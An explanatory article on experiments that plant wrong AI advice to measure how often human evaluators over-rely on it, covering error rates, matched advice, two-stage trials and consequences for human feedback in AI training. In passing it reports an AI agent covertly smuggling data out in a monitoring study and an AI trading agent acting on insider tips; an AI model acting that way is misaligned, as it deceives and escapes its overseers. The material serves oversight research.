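# Experiments that give evaluators deliberately wrong AI advice to measure overreliance

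## What experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice measure

Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice measure how readily people follow an AI system when it is mistaken. Each participant, or evaluator, judges a series of items with the help of AI advice, which may be a label, an answer, an argument, an explanation or a critique. Some of the advice is correct and some is wrong, but only the experimenter knows which. The evaluators' answers on the items with wrong advice show whether they can tell bad advice from good or simply follow whatever they are given. The method comes from psychology and the study of automation. AI safety researchers now use it to find out how much human oversight of AI systems can itself rely on AI.

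In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each screen showed a table of emissions and a sentence giving the company's figure for one year, "according to the AI". Workers marked the figure as correct or incorrect. One table lists 869 tonnes for 2019 and 533 tonnes for 2020. A planted error, meaning advice that the experimenter knows is wrong, might give the 2020 emissions as 869 tonnes. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand without using an AI (a Wizard of Oz study), and experts had worked out the correct values beforehand. The researchers therefore know that a worker who accepts 869 tonnes for 2020 has followed wrong advice.

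### Why agreement rates say little

Outside the laboratory, an evaluator's rate of agreement with the AI is the easiest thing to record, but by itself it is nearly useless. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no items, and three evaluators each agree with it 90 times. Anna checks carefully and rejects only the ten wrong verdicts, so she gets all 100 items right. Ben rejects ten verdicts at random, so on average he accepts nine of the ten wrong ones and gets 82 items right. Carla checks badly, accepting all ten wrong verdicts and rejecting ten correct ones, so she gets 80 right. With the same 90% agreement rate, Anna follows none of the wrong advice, Ben follows 90% of it on average, and Carla follows all of it.

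An evaluator who accepts everything without looking gets 90 of the hundred items right, which is more than Ben or Carla. The ten errors are scattered among the items, and nobody will notice them without already having the right answers.

The remedy is to sort the trials by whether the advice was right before counting anything:

| | Evaluator follows the advice | Evaluator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
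| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

In the table, overreliance is following wrong advice and underreliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives the same definitions. Beck and colleagues use the same table, but say that a worker who accepts a wrong figure "undercorrects" and one who rejects a right figure "overcorrects". Both rows matter because anyone can avoid overreliance entirely by rejecting all advice.

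The table also shows why experimenters plant errors instead of waiting for them. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each person judges ten items, the bottom row averages one trial per person. Beck and colleagues scored seven tables per worker and put errors in four of them. That puts more trials in the bottom row, but it also makes the AI much less accurate than one most people would keep using.

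Rejecting wrong advice on a yes-or-no item means getting it right, but when there are more options, an evaluator can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected an incorrect suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time.

Measured overreliance also depends on the answer key. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), dropping 23 ambiguous images from a set of 50 lowered the overreliance rate from 15.6% to 11.4%, although no participant had changed an answer. In one case in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), raters seemed to have overrelied on an AI's verdict that the record of another AI agent's work looked suspicious. When the researchers read the record, they found the agent smuggling data out, as the verdict described.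 The raters were right, but they were counted as overreliant because the label apparently recorded whether the agent's covert task had succeeded, not whether the agent had behaved suspiciously.

### The same mistake made alone

Even with a perfect answer key, the overreliance cell of the table can overstate the AI's influence. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored educational videos before seeing any AI scores. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The AI caught the error. If it had praised the explanation instead, all twelve would have counted as overreliant, even though they had accepted the explanation before seeing the AI's scores.

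In a stricter sense, overreliance means following AI advice when the evaluator would have done better not to. Measuring it requires a comparison with the judgment the same person would have made on the same item without the AI. Experimenters can approximate this comparison in two ways.

In a two-stage trial, the evaluator answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. When the advice on a yes-or-no item is wrong, an evaluator who switches from the right answer to the wrong one was very probably misled by it. An evaluator who is wrong both times had already made the same mistake as the AI before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis show that researchers disagree about this second case. The view they call traditional counts it as overreliance because the final answer matches the wrong advice. A newer view, from 2023, excludes it and considers only trials where the evaluator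 and the AI disagreed at first. Of the 22 experiments, ten follow the traditional view, ten follow the newer one, and two use a third scheme. Two papers can therefore report "overreliance" rates that are not comparable.

Experimenters can instead use an unassisted baseline, in which comparable people judge the same items without AI advice, and subtract that group's error rate from the error rate of people who saw the advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) shows why the baseline is needed. It counted a participant as over-relying whenever they got a question wrong that the AI had also got wrong, and it applied the same score to a control group that never saw the AI. Even the control group had an over-reliance rate, though it was significantly lower than the rates of the groups that saw the wrong suggestions. Only that difference can be attributed to the AI.

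An unassisted baseline gives only a group average, so it cannot show which evaluators the AI misled. The two-stage trial can, but it changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that making people commit to an answer before they see the advice can itself reduce overreliance. A two-stage experiment may therefore underestimate overreliance in a workplace where evaluators see the AI's verdict from the start.

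### Judges, advisors and cockpits

The two-stage trial comes from psychology. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, studied decisions in which one person, the judge, has the final say and another, the advisor, can only recommend. In the version that became standard, the judge estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees the advisor's estimate and may revise. The size of the revision shows how much weight the judge gave the advice. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed this work at length in *Advice taking and decision-making*, and Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, later counted 143 more studies from 2006 to 2020.

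The advisors in this literature were mostly human, and studies repeatedly found that people listened to them too little. *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tended to put more weight on their own opinion than on the advisor's, which is underreliance if the advisor's judgment is as good as their own.

Studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). Most of those studies used advice as simple as a single label. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to chatbots. Participants first answered 30 questions alone. They then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with a chatbot instructed to argue for a right or a wrong answer, and answered again.

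In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots flying scenarios in cockpits with computerised displays. They used the term "automation bias" to mean using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for the information oneself. It causes errors of omission, where the pilot misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where the pilot acts on a wrong system message.

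Aviation Today (2000) described simulator trials on the Los Angeles to San Francisco route that tested for errors of commission. The experimenters programmed the crew-alerting display to announce an engine fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of fire. The magazine added that the pilots may not have trusted the computer blindly, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but its main purpose is to measure what pilots do, and they shut down the engine in either case. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise define overreliance as a behaviour and not as a feeling of trust, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace an experiment like this one.

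AI advice can mislead by omission. A critique that lists three flaws and misses a fourth contains no false statement, but it can lead an evaluator to stop looking for more.

### Why AI oversight needs this test

AI developers depend on human judgment at several points. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers use their preferences to train a reward model, which predicts which output a person would prefer. Developers then train the original model to score well with the reward model. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) also rest on human ratings. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that raters recognise good performance,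 and the other uses of human ratings depend on the same assumption.

That assumption becomes less likely to hold as outputs get longer and more technical, and the natural response is to give the raters AI help. Jain and colleagues call this rater assistance, in which an AI points out flaws in the output or takes over part of the rating task. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also proposes showing raters AI-written critiques, but acknowledges that raters may find it hard to judge whether a critique is accurate.

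Suppose a model writes an answer containing a false claim, and the AI assistant marks the claim as accurate. A rater who would have caught the error without help accepts the assistant's verdict. The answer enters the training data as a good one, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training makes the model produce more of them. If the rater is grading a test of the model instead, the model looks more accurate than it is. Beck and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in data labelling, where the labels that people accept from today's systems train the next generation.

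Adding more raters will not necessarily correct the errors that wrong AI advice causes. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, because their mistakes fell partly on different items. When raters make the same mistake because they all saw the same wrong verdict, the majority vote is wrong too. Beck and colleagues warn that, for this reason, agreement among annotators who saw the same suggestions can overstate the quality of their labels.

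Overall accuracy can also hide overreliance. When Shi and colleagues gave raters candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy by plurality vote of three raters fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, where a human check is worth having, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The errors were not planted, and the researchers call the comparison observational, so the drop does not isolate the AI's influence.

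One of their items illustrates such a loss. Raters judged whether an AI trading agent was deceptive when it bought shares after receiving insider tips and then disclosed the tips' role in a report to its manager. The answer key says the report is not deceptive, and three unassisted raters agreed. Three others saw the AI's candidate answers, with a short argument for "deceptive" and another for "not deceptive". All three chose "deceptive" even though the correct answer was also shown, and they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters. Shi and colleagues picked this item because it shows the pattern so clearly, and a comparison of six raters is weak evidence.

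Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that any method of scalable oversight, meaning a way for a weaker judge to check a stronger AI, should be compared with simply deferring to the model. They used questions on which the model was right 75% of the time. A judge who always deferred would score 75% without catching any of the model's errors, so a judge who reaches 75% after a long conversation with the model may have added nothing.

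Testing people with deliberately wrong advice remains necessary as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as systems become more capable, because the wrong outputs look more convincing. Errors also become rarer. When an AI is right 99 times in 100, a rater who approves everything makes only one mistake per hundred items, so data from ordinary use contain almost no trials that could distinguish that rater from a careful one.

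## Preparing the wrong advice

### Where the error sits

An experimenter who plants an error must first decide whether to put it in the item the evaluator judges, in the AI advice about that item, or in both.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) inserted errors into scientific manuscripts and recorded whether AI reviewers noticed them. One kind of alteration changed "a 2.25× speed-up" in the abstract to 2.5× but left the original figure in the results section. This measures how well a reviewer finds errors, but measuring reliance also requires showing the reviewer some advice about the manuscript.

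Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which the error was in the advice. The more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, workers judge the AI's own figure, so the item is also the advice.

When the advice is a critique, the item and the critique can be right or wrong independently of each other. That gives four cells:

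| | Valid critique | False critique |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound item** | The critique finds no fault. Measures how often evaluators reject sound work anyway. | The critique invents a fault. Measures how often evaluators reject sound work after bad advice. |
| **Flawed item** | The critique names the real flaw. Measures whether evaluators use good help. | The critique approves the item or blames the wrong passage. Measures how often evaluators miss a flaw after bad advice. |

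An evaluator who ignores all criticism can appear careful if the experiment omits some combinations of item and critique. For example, if every false critique invents a fault in a sound item, only flawed items with valid critiques will expose this evaluator. Pairing a flawed item with a false critique takes the most work, because the experimenter needs two errors that fit together. But this is the pairing that matters for AI training, where an assistant approves a false claim and the rater accepts it.

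Flawed items need a written record of what is wrong with them. Without one, an evaluator who rejects a flawed answer because of a problem it doesn't have would count as having caught the error. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people wrote deliberately misleading answers, and other workers looked for the flaws with or without AI-written critiques. The researchers asked the writers to note the flaw they had intended, usually one per answer, because counting accepted critiques would not separate valid critiques from misleading critiques of good answers. Workers with AI critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for workers without them.

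Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, had a language model make valid expert critiques of video captions faulty. For example, if an expert pointed out that a man is wearing black, not white, the model can replace the correct point with a wrong one (he is wearing blue) or delete the necessary correction altogether. It can also delete only the remedy, leaving the remark that the man is not wearing white. If the caption was already right, the model adds a false complaint.

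This method suits experiments on reliance because changing one point in a critique barely alters its length or tone. A critique without its remedy is still true, though, so it is unhelpful rather than wrong. Cen and colleagues tested the damage by training models on the critiques, not by showing them to human evaluators, so their results don't measure how strongly each fault would mislead a person. A model trained on the intact critiques picked the better of two captions 89.8% of the time. This fell to 47.1%, slightly worse than chance, with inaccurate critiques and to 56.6% with incomplete ones.

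### Where the wrong advice comes from

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists whether and how 18 studies of AI advice introduced errors. The methods range from injecting plausible misinformation into a chatbot's replies to recording the mistakes a chatbot made on its own in ten clinical scenarios.

Experimenters have the most control when they write the errors by hand. They can choose exactly what is wrong, show everyone the same advice, and prepare right and wrong versions that differ in a single detail. However, hand-written errors may not look much like real AI mistakes. Starting from real output partly solves this problem. Beck and colleagues copied types of error that language models had made on the same kind of table, and Dong and colleagues took real AI scores for teaching videos and moved some of them by at least two points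 on a five-point scale.

Researchers can use hidden prompts to produce wrong advice in the AI's own style. Jones and colleagues instructed their chatbot to argue for a wrong answer, and Shaw and Nave used hidden prompts with reasoning problems. Unlike a prepared text, the chatbot can answer a participant's objections. But each participant has a different conversation, and some will get more persuasive arguments than others. The chatbot may also concede partway through, so researchers have to check the transcripts to confirm that it gave the wrong advice. The method loses some realism as well, because a model told to defend a wrong answer may hedge less, or differently, than one that is simply mistaken.

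In consultancy, where an AI argues for one answer to a judge, the experimenter can assign the AI the wrong side. The experimenter can then set the error rate exactly, and can give the same question to two judges, with the AI arguing for the right answer to one and a wrong answer to the other. But the AI will sometimes defend answers it would never have given by itself. Especially on easy questions, assigned consultancy therefore tests how judges respond to an advocate, and they may respond differently to an ordinary AI mistake.

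Experimenters can use a weak model to produce wrong advice without instructing it to make mistakes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to tell lies from truth in game-show transcripts with help from a good or a poor AI adviser. With the poor adviser and no information about its quality, they did worse than they could have done alone. Their accuracy recovered once they learned how good the adviser was. Experimenters who use a weak model must decide what to tell participants about it, because that may change the result as much as the model's errors do. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* covers another experiment with an AI that was usually wrong.

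When a weak model supplies the wrong advice, the experimenter cannot choose which items it gets wrong, and its mistakes may be cruder than those of the strong systems that people will have to oversee. But its mistakes form patterns, as real ones do. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, trained a disease-screening model on data with too many cases of dengue fever, so that much of its advice pointed to dengue. An evaluator can learn a pattern like that, which may help or harm their judgment, but can learn only the overall error rate from errors scattered at random.

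The most realistic wrong advice comes from a real model's own mistakes. The experimenter runs the model, compares its output with the answer key and sorts the items by whether the model was right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, this gave 46 items on which the AI was right and 76 on which it was wrong. Items an AI gets wrong are often unusual, and many will be hard for people too, so a low score on them may reflect their difficulty instead of the advice. To account for this, the researchers compared people who saw the AI's two leading answers with unassisted people on the same items. People who saw the AI's answers scored 17.4 percentage points higher on items the AI got right and 5.3 points higher on items it got wrong, but the second difference was not significant.

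A middle course is to pick tasks on which a real model is bound to fail, so that the error is the AI's own but the experimenter knows in advance when it will occur. In one of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues list, an AI-generated customer persona makes up an answer to a question it has no data on.

To estimate how many of a particular system's errors its users will miss, an experiment can use only errors that the system made naturally. When the aim is to compare two interfaces or two groups of evaluators, it matters more that everyone sees the same errors, and edited versions of real mistakes seem to be the best compromise.

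### How often the AI should be wrong

For statistical purposes, the best error rate is 50%. The experimenter usually wants to know the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If answers vary about equally in both cases and the trials are independent, the variance of that gap is proportional to

1/(number of right-advice trials) + 1/(number of wrong-advice trials).

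With 40 trials, half of them wrong, the sum is 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.10. With ten wrong trials it is 0.13, and with three it is 0.36. To match the precision of the 50% design, an experiment therefore needs a third more trials if 25% are wrong, 3.6 times as many if 7.5% are wrong, and about 25 times as many if 1% are wrong.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) accepted having few wrong trials for the sake of realism. Their participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from a face-recognition model that was right 92.9% of the time. The model was wrong on 14 of the 192 pairs of faces in the first experiment, and on three of the 40 trials in each block of the second. The researchers wanted to know whether wrong advice does more harm when mismatched faces are rare. For one comparison, the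 odds ratio was 0.57 with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 3.61, which is compatible with a very large effect in either direction. The few wrong trials also involve only a few faces, so one unusually hard pair can move the average.

An error rate of 50% is not always suitable, because on a yes-or-no task an AI that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin flip, and anyone who checks a few answers will notice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's use of an AI depends on the errors they have seen. The 577 participants watched a diagram-drawing tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts, then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

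Seeing more errors clearly reduced use, with the average bid falling from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. This six-cent drop was smaller than one might expect. If the tool had kept failing at the rate people had seen, an attempt would have been worth 45 cents to those who saw one error and 25 cents to those who saw five, a drop of 20 cents.

Many experiments use an error rate below 50% but high enough that errors aren't rare. The AI was wrong on 25% of trials in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) and on 20% in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a higher rate, with errors planted in three of five tasks. With only three such tasks, one person's overreliance rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

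The error rate of the advice also affects how to interpret overall accuracy. In one condition of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed right advice 68% of the time and wrong advice 56% of the time. In another, they followed both more often, at 77% and 64%. Because three quarters of the advice was right, the extra agreement raised accuracy from about 62% to 67%. If half the advice had been wrong, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. At a low error rate, an interface can therefore seem to improve people's decisions when it only makes them agree with the advice more often.

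The most important objection to high error rates is that people may miss errors more often when errors are rare. If so, an experiment with 50% wrong advice would underestimate overreliance on an AI that is rarely wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence. In this study, 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Participants learned after every mission whether the aid had been right. Those with the more reliable aid were more likely to accept its wrong advice, and showing them more of the aid's calculations did not remove the difference.

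Something similar happens without AI advice when the flawed items are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who labelled images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven missed even more, because voting increases errors when the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

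Kokje and colleagues' result is less clear. They reduced the share of mismatched faces from 50% to 10% and 5% and found no significant change in accuracy, although people became more inclined to answer "match". They point out that an earlier study that found more missed mismatches had given participants feedback. Their null result is only weak evidence against the other findings because their participants saw so few mismatches.

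Evaluators may miss rare errors because checking for them isn't worth the time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs containing planted errors. Under its instructions, each check counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking everything in a brief took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs were defective. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The experiment did not test people, but the same arithmetic applies to them, so someone who stops checking a very reliable AI may be using their time sensibly, even though they will accept nearly every error it makes.

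An experimenter can partly separate the error rate that people experience from the error rate in the scored trials. In a field experiment on a labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20% but varied it among the practice-like images on which workers received feedback. When they raised the share in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Experiment reports should therefore also state the error rate in the practice and feedback trials.

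### Matching right and wrong advice

If wrong advice appears mostly on hard items, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of difficulty. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that people seek help from automation more on difficult tasks and are more influenced by it. The cleanest solution is to give half the participants correct advice on an item and the other half wrong advice on the same item, then swap the groups on the next item. Experimenters who use the AI's natural errors can do this only if they also write correct advice for the items the AI got wrong.

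The wrong explanations should also match the right ones in length and specificity. Otherwise, evaluators may respond to the style without considering the content. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) treats the length of AI answers as a possible influence on whether people detect errors.

Plausibility is harder to equalise because it has no natural unit, but experimenters can vary it on purpose. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) separated plausible from implausible failures to spot a person near the track, and varied how many images in a sequence the failure affected. Dong and colleagues used the size of the error to vary plausibility. Their experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A single catch rate for planted errors is therefore hard to interpret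 unless the experimenter reports how large the errors were.

The kind of error also affects how often it is caught, at least by AI reviewers. In one set-up of *Cross-Context Review* (2026), they caught 48% of factual errors but only 13% of errors that depended on context.

Planted errors also need screening. Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 planted scores, either because the experts' own scores showed no clear consensus or because nobody could have identified the error from the video alone. This keeps the answer key reliable, but it also removes the errors that people are least able to catch. The 44% catch rate for the remaining 26 planted scores may therefore overstate how often people would catch errors in ordinary use, where nobody screens the AI's mistakes.

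The direction of the error may also affect whether evaluators catch it. Dong and colleagues' experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. But there were only nine generous scores and 17 harsh ones, all on different videos or criteria, so the difference could come from the items. Vicente and Matute avoided this problem by having participants classify tissue samples for an invented disease. One version of the instructions said that mostly dark cells meant disease, and the other said that mostly light cells did. Reversing the rule let them counterbalance false alarms and missed diagnoses. They found no significant difference between the two.

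Intuitions about which errors are damaging can be wrong. Anthis and colleagues expected people to lose more confidence in a tool that failed on easy diagrams than in one that failed on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, and the difference was not significant.

Experimenters normally randomize the order of right and wrong advice because people's early experience with an AI can change how much they rely on it later. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first completed a round with only correct predictions and feedback on their own performance. Afterwards they relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people followed an AI less after seeing it fail at the start. Experimenters can deliberately open with a round of correct advice to study how people treat an AI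 they have come to trust, but in other experiments such a round would bias the results.

Mixing AIs of different quality within one session may also weaken their effects. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, automation made people more efficient on difficult tasks when each block used a single kind of aid. The gain was less apparent when trials with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or no aid came in random order.

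### The emissions experiment

Beck and colleagues' experiment combined these choices. They picked ten tables, some easy and some hard for non-experts, and showed them to every worker after a tutorial and two examples. The first three tables were the same for everyone, but the suggested figures were all right for some workers and all wrong for others. The seven scored tables followed in random order, four of them with wrong suggestions. Overall, the AI was wrong on either 40% or 70% of the tables.

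The planted errors were based on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Some figures came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, and some had a wrong digit. Others broke a rule printed on the screen, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. Workers caught about 82% of the digit errors and 77% of the figures from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. They spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones.

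The four scored errors each represented a different type of mistake, so the percentage for each type apparently comes from a single table. Although the 31% is a precise estimate for one difficult table, it is a poor guide to rule-based errors in general. The researchers acknowledge that the study had no unassisted baseline, so it is unknown how many of these mistakes the AI caused.

The suggestion in the table for the company BlackBerry was right, but only 21% of workers handled that table correctly, because recognising the figure as right took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting. Each worker saw three right suggestions, so one table like this can add 26 percentage points to the rate at which workers reject right advice.

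Workers who began with three wrong suggestions performed about the same on the remaining seven tables as workers who began with three right ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or checked each table afresh. Many may instead have never noticed the early errors, since nothing in the procedure seems to have pointed them out. That would explain why first impressions mattered in the experiments that gave feedback but not in this one. The researchers could not study order further because their software did not record the sequence in which each worker saw the other seven tables.

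A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference either, but attitudes to AI did matter. Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with less favourable views later accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues present this as a main finding, but it depends on the error rate. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured general suspicion. A worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the sceptics could well have lost their advantage, because they also rejected more correct figures.

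The remaining manipulation varied effort by having half the workers only mark a wrong figure as incorrect and the other half also type in the correct value. Beck and colleagues' descriptions of the effect on accuracy do not quite agree. In the abstract, they write that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. In the descriptive results, workers with the extra task accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In the regression, which adjusts for workers' characteristics and time spent, accuracy did not change.

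In all three accounts, the extra work made people correct the AI less often, but there is no sign that it made them less accurate overall. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy could rise only if the rate of wrongly rejected figures fell by over a third more than the rate of wrongly accepted ones rose. Readers who know only the abstract would probably conclude that the requirement did harm on balance, which the data do not support.

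Accepting and rejecting the advice should take equal effort in such an experiment. If rejecting it takes more typing, some of the measured overreliance is just reluctance to type. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of workers judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

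## Running the trials

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave laypeople 30 school science questions, each with two possible answers. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence figure, such as 85%, and answered again. Finally, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. The AI was simulated, and in one version the researchers drew each confidence figure at random between 50% and 95%, then made the AI's answer correct with that probability.

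This is a two-stage trial, the format that Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Four of the 22 used one-stage trials, in which the advice appears together with the item, and at least two of those four used both formats. The format can affect how much overreliance an experiment finds, as can smaller decisions about instructions, pay and exclusions.

### From consent to debriefing

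A session usually opens with a consent form, instructions, a comprehension check and practice items. A questionnaire and a debriefing follow the scored trials.

Researchers check comprehension because people who misunderstand the task may follow wrong advice for that reason alone. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with an AI's help, correct their answers to a ten-question test until every answer was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which people judged used-car prices, excluded 12 people who failed the check twice. Excluding people makes the data cleaner. But inattentive people may also be the most likely to accept wrong advice, so the remaining participants could be more careful than a real workforce.

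Exclusion rules should not depend on how often someone follows the AI. A participant who accepts everything may be clicking through for the money, or may be the kind of evaluator the experiment is meant to detect. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used a rule that avoids this problem. Participants looked at a photo of a meal and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The researchers dropped 49 of the 260 people because they kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, which neither right nor wrong advice would have led them to do. Jones and colleagues mixed in very easy questions that looked like the real ones, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry".

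Measures that keep people attentive can also change their reliance. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features the AI had highlighted before giving a final answer. This showed that they had read the advice, but many people at work would not read it so closely. The car-price experiment kept each listing on screen for at least 20 seconds, which may have led some people to check more than they otherwise would.

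Experimenters also have to decide what to tell participants about the AI's accuracy. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, used a fictitious AI that assessed defendants' guilt and was wrong in a third of cases. They did not disclose this error rate, because officials who use such systems usually don't know it either. If experimenters give a figure, it should match the AI's accuracy in the scored trials. If participants are told that the AI is 90% accurate but half its advice is wrong, they may follow it because they believed the experimenter.

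Feedback after each trial lets participants work out how accurate the AI is. Jones and colleagues found that participants needed feedback to learn to discount a chatbot that was always wrong. An experiment about reviewers who rarely find out whether they were right should therefore leave feedback out of the scored trials.

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to check the AI's advice. Srinivasan and Thomason paid laypeople $1 plus 10 cents for each correct final answer, so up to three quarters of the pay depended on accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 and gave $3 to the top performer in each batch of participants, which leaves most people with little to gain from checking any single item. In a two-stage trial, paying only for the final answer may encourage people to rush the initial one, since they know help is coming. Experimenters could avoid this by basing pay on one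 of the two answers, picked at random afterwards.

Advice can also be optional. In one condition of Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. This resembles how many people use AI, but it complicates the analysis, because people who ask for advice may be less confident or facing harder items. To estimate the effect of offering advice, the experimenter should compare everyone who had the button, including those who never clicked it, with everyone who did not have it.

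Most of these experiments involve some deception, since the experimenter presents advice as help while knowing that it is wrong. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review also used a simulated AI. Jones and colleagues' consent form warned that the study required some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. Such a warning is fairer to participants but may make them more suspicious than ordinary users. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) did not plant errors, so the researchers could tell participants that there was no deception. An experimenter who uses a real model's own mistakes can avoid most of the deception by truthfully telling participants that the advice may be wrong.

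The debriefing should reveal the purpose of the study, identify the wrong advice, and give the correct answers. Otherwise, a participant who has spent five minutes hearing a chatbot defend a false claim about physics may leave believing it.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Having evaluators commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice could reduce overreliance in two ways. Working through the item alone may help them notice the AI's errors, so they would reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Or they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have given, so they would follow both right and wrong advice less often.

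Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary one-stage advice with three ways of making people think: answering first, waiting 30 seconds for the advice, and clicking a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with ordinary advice chose the same one 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the other three conditions. Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for answering first. But the 48% pools all three conditions, and the researchers found no significant differences among them, so the result is weak evidence about answering first in particular. Overall, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with ordinary advice (56%) and with the three interventions (57%), so the interventions must have made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right.

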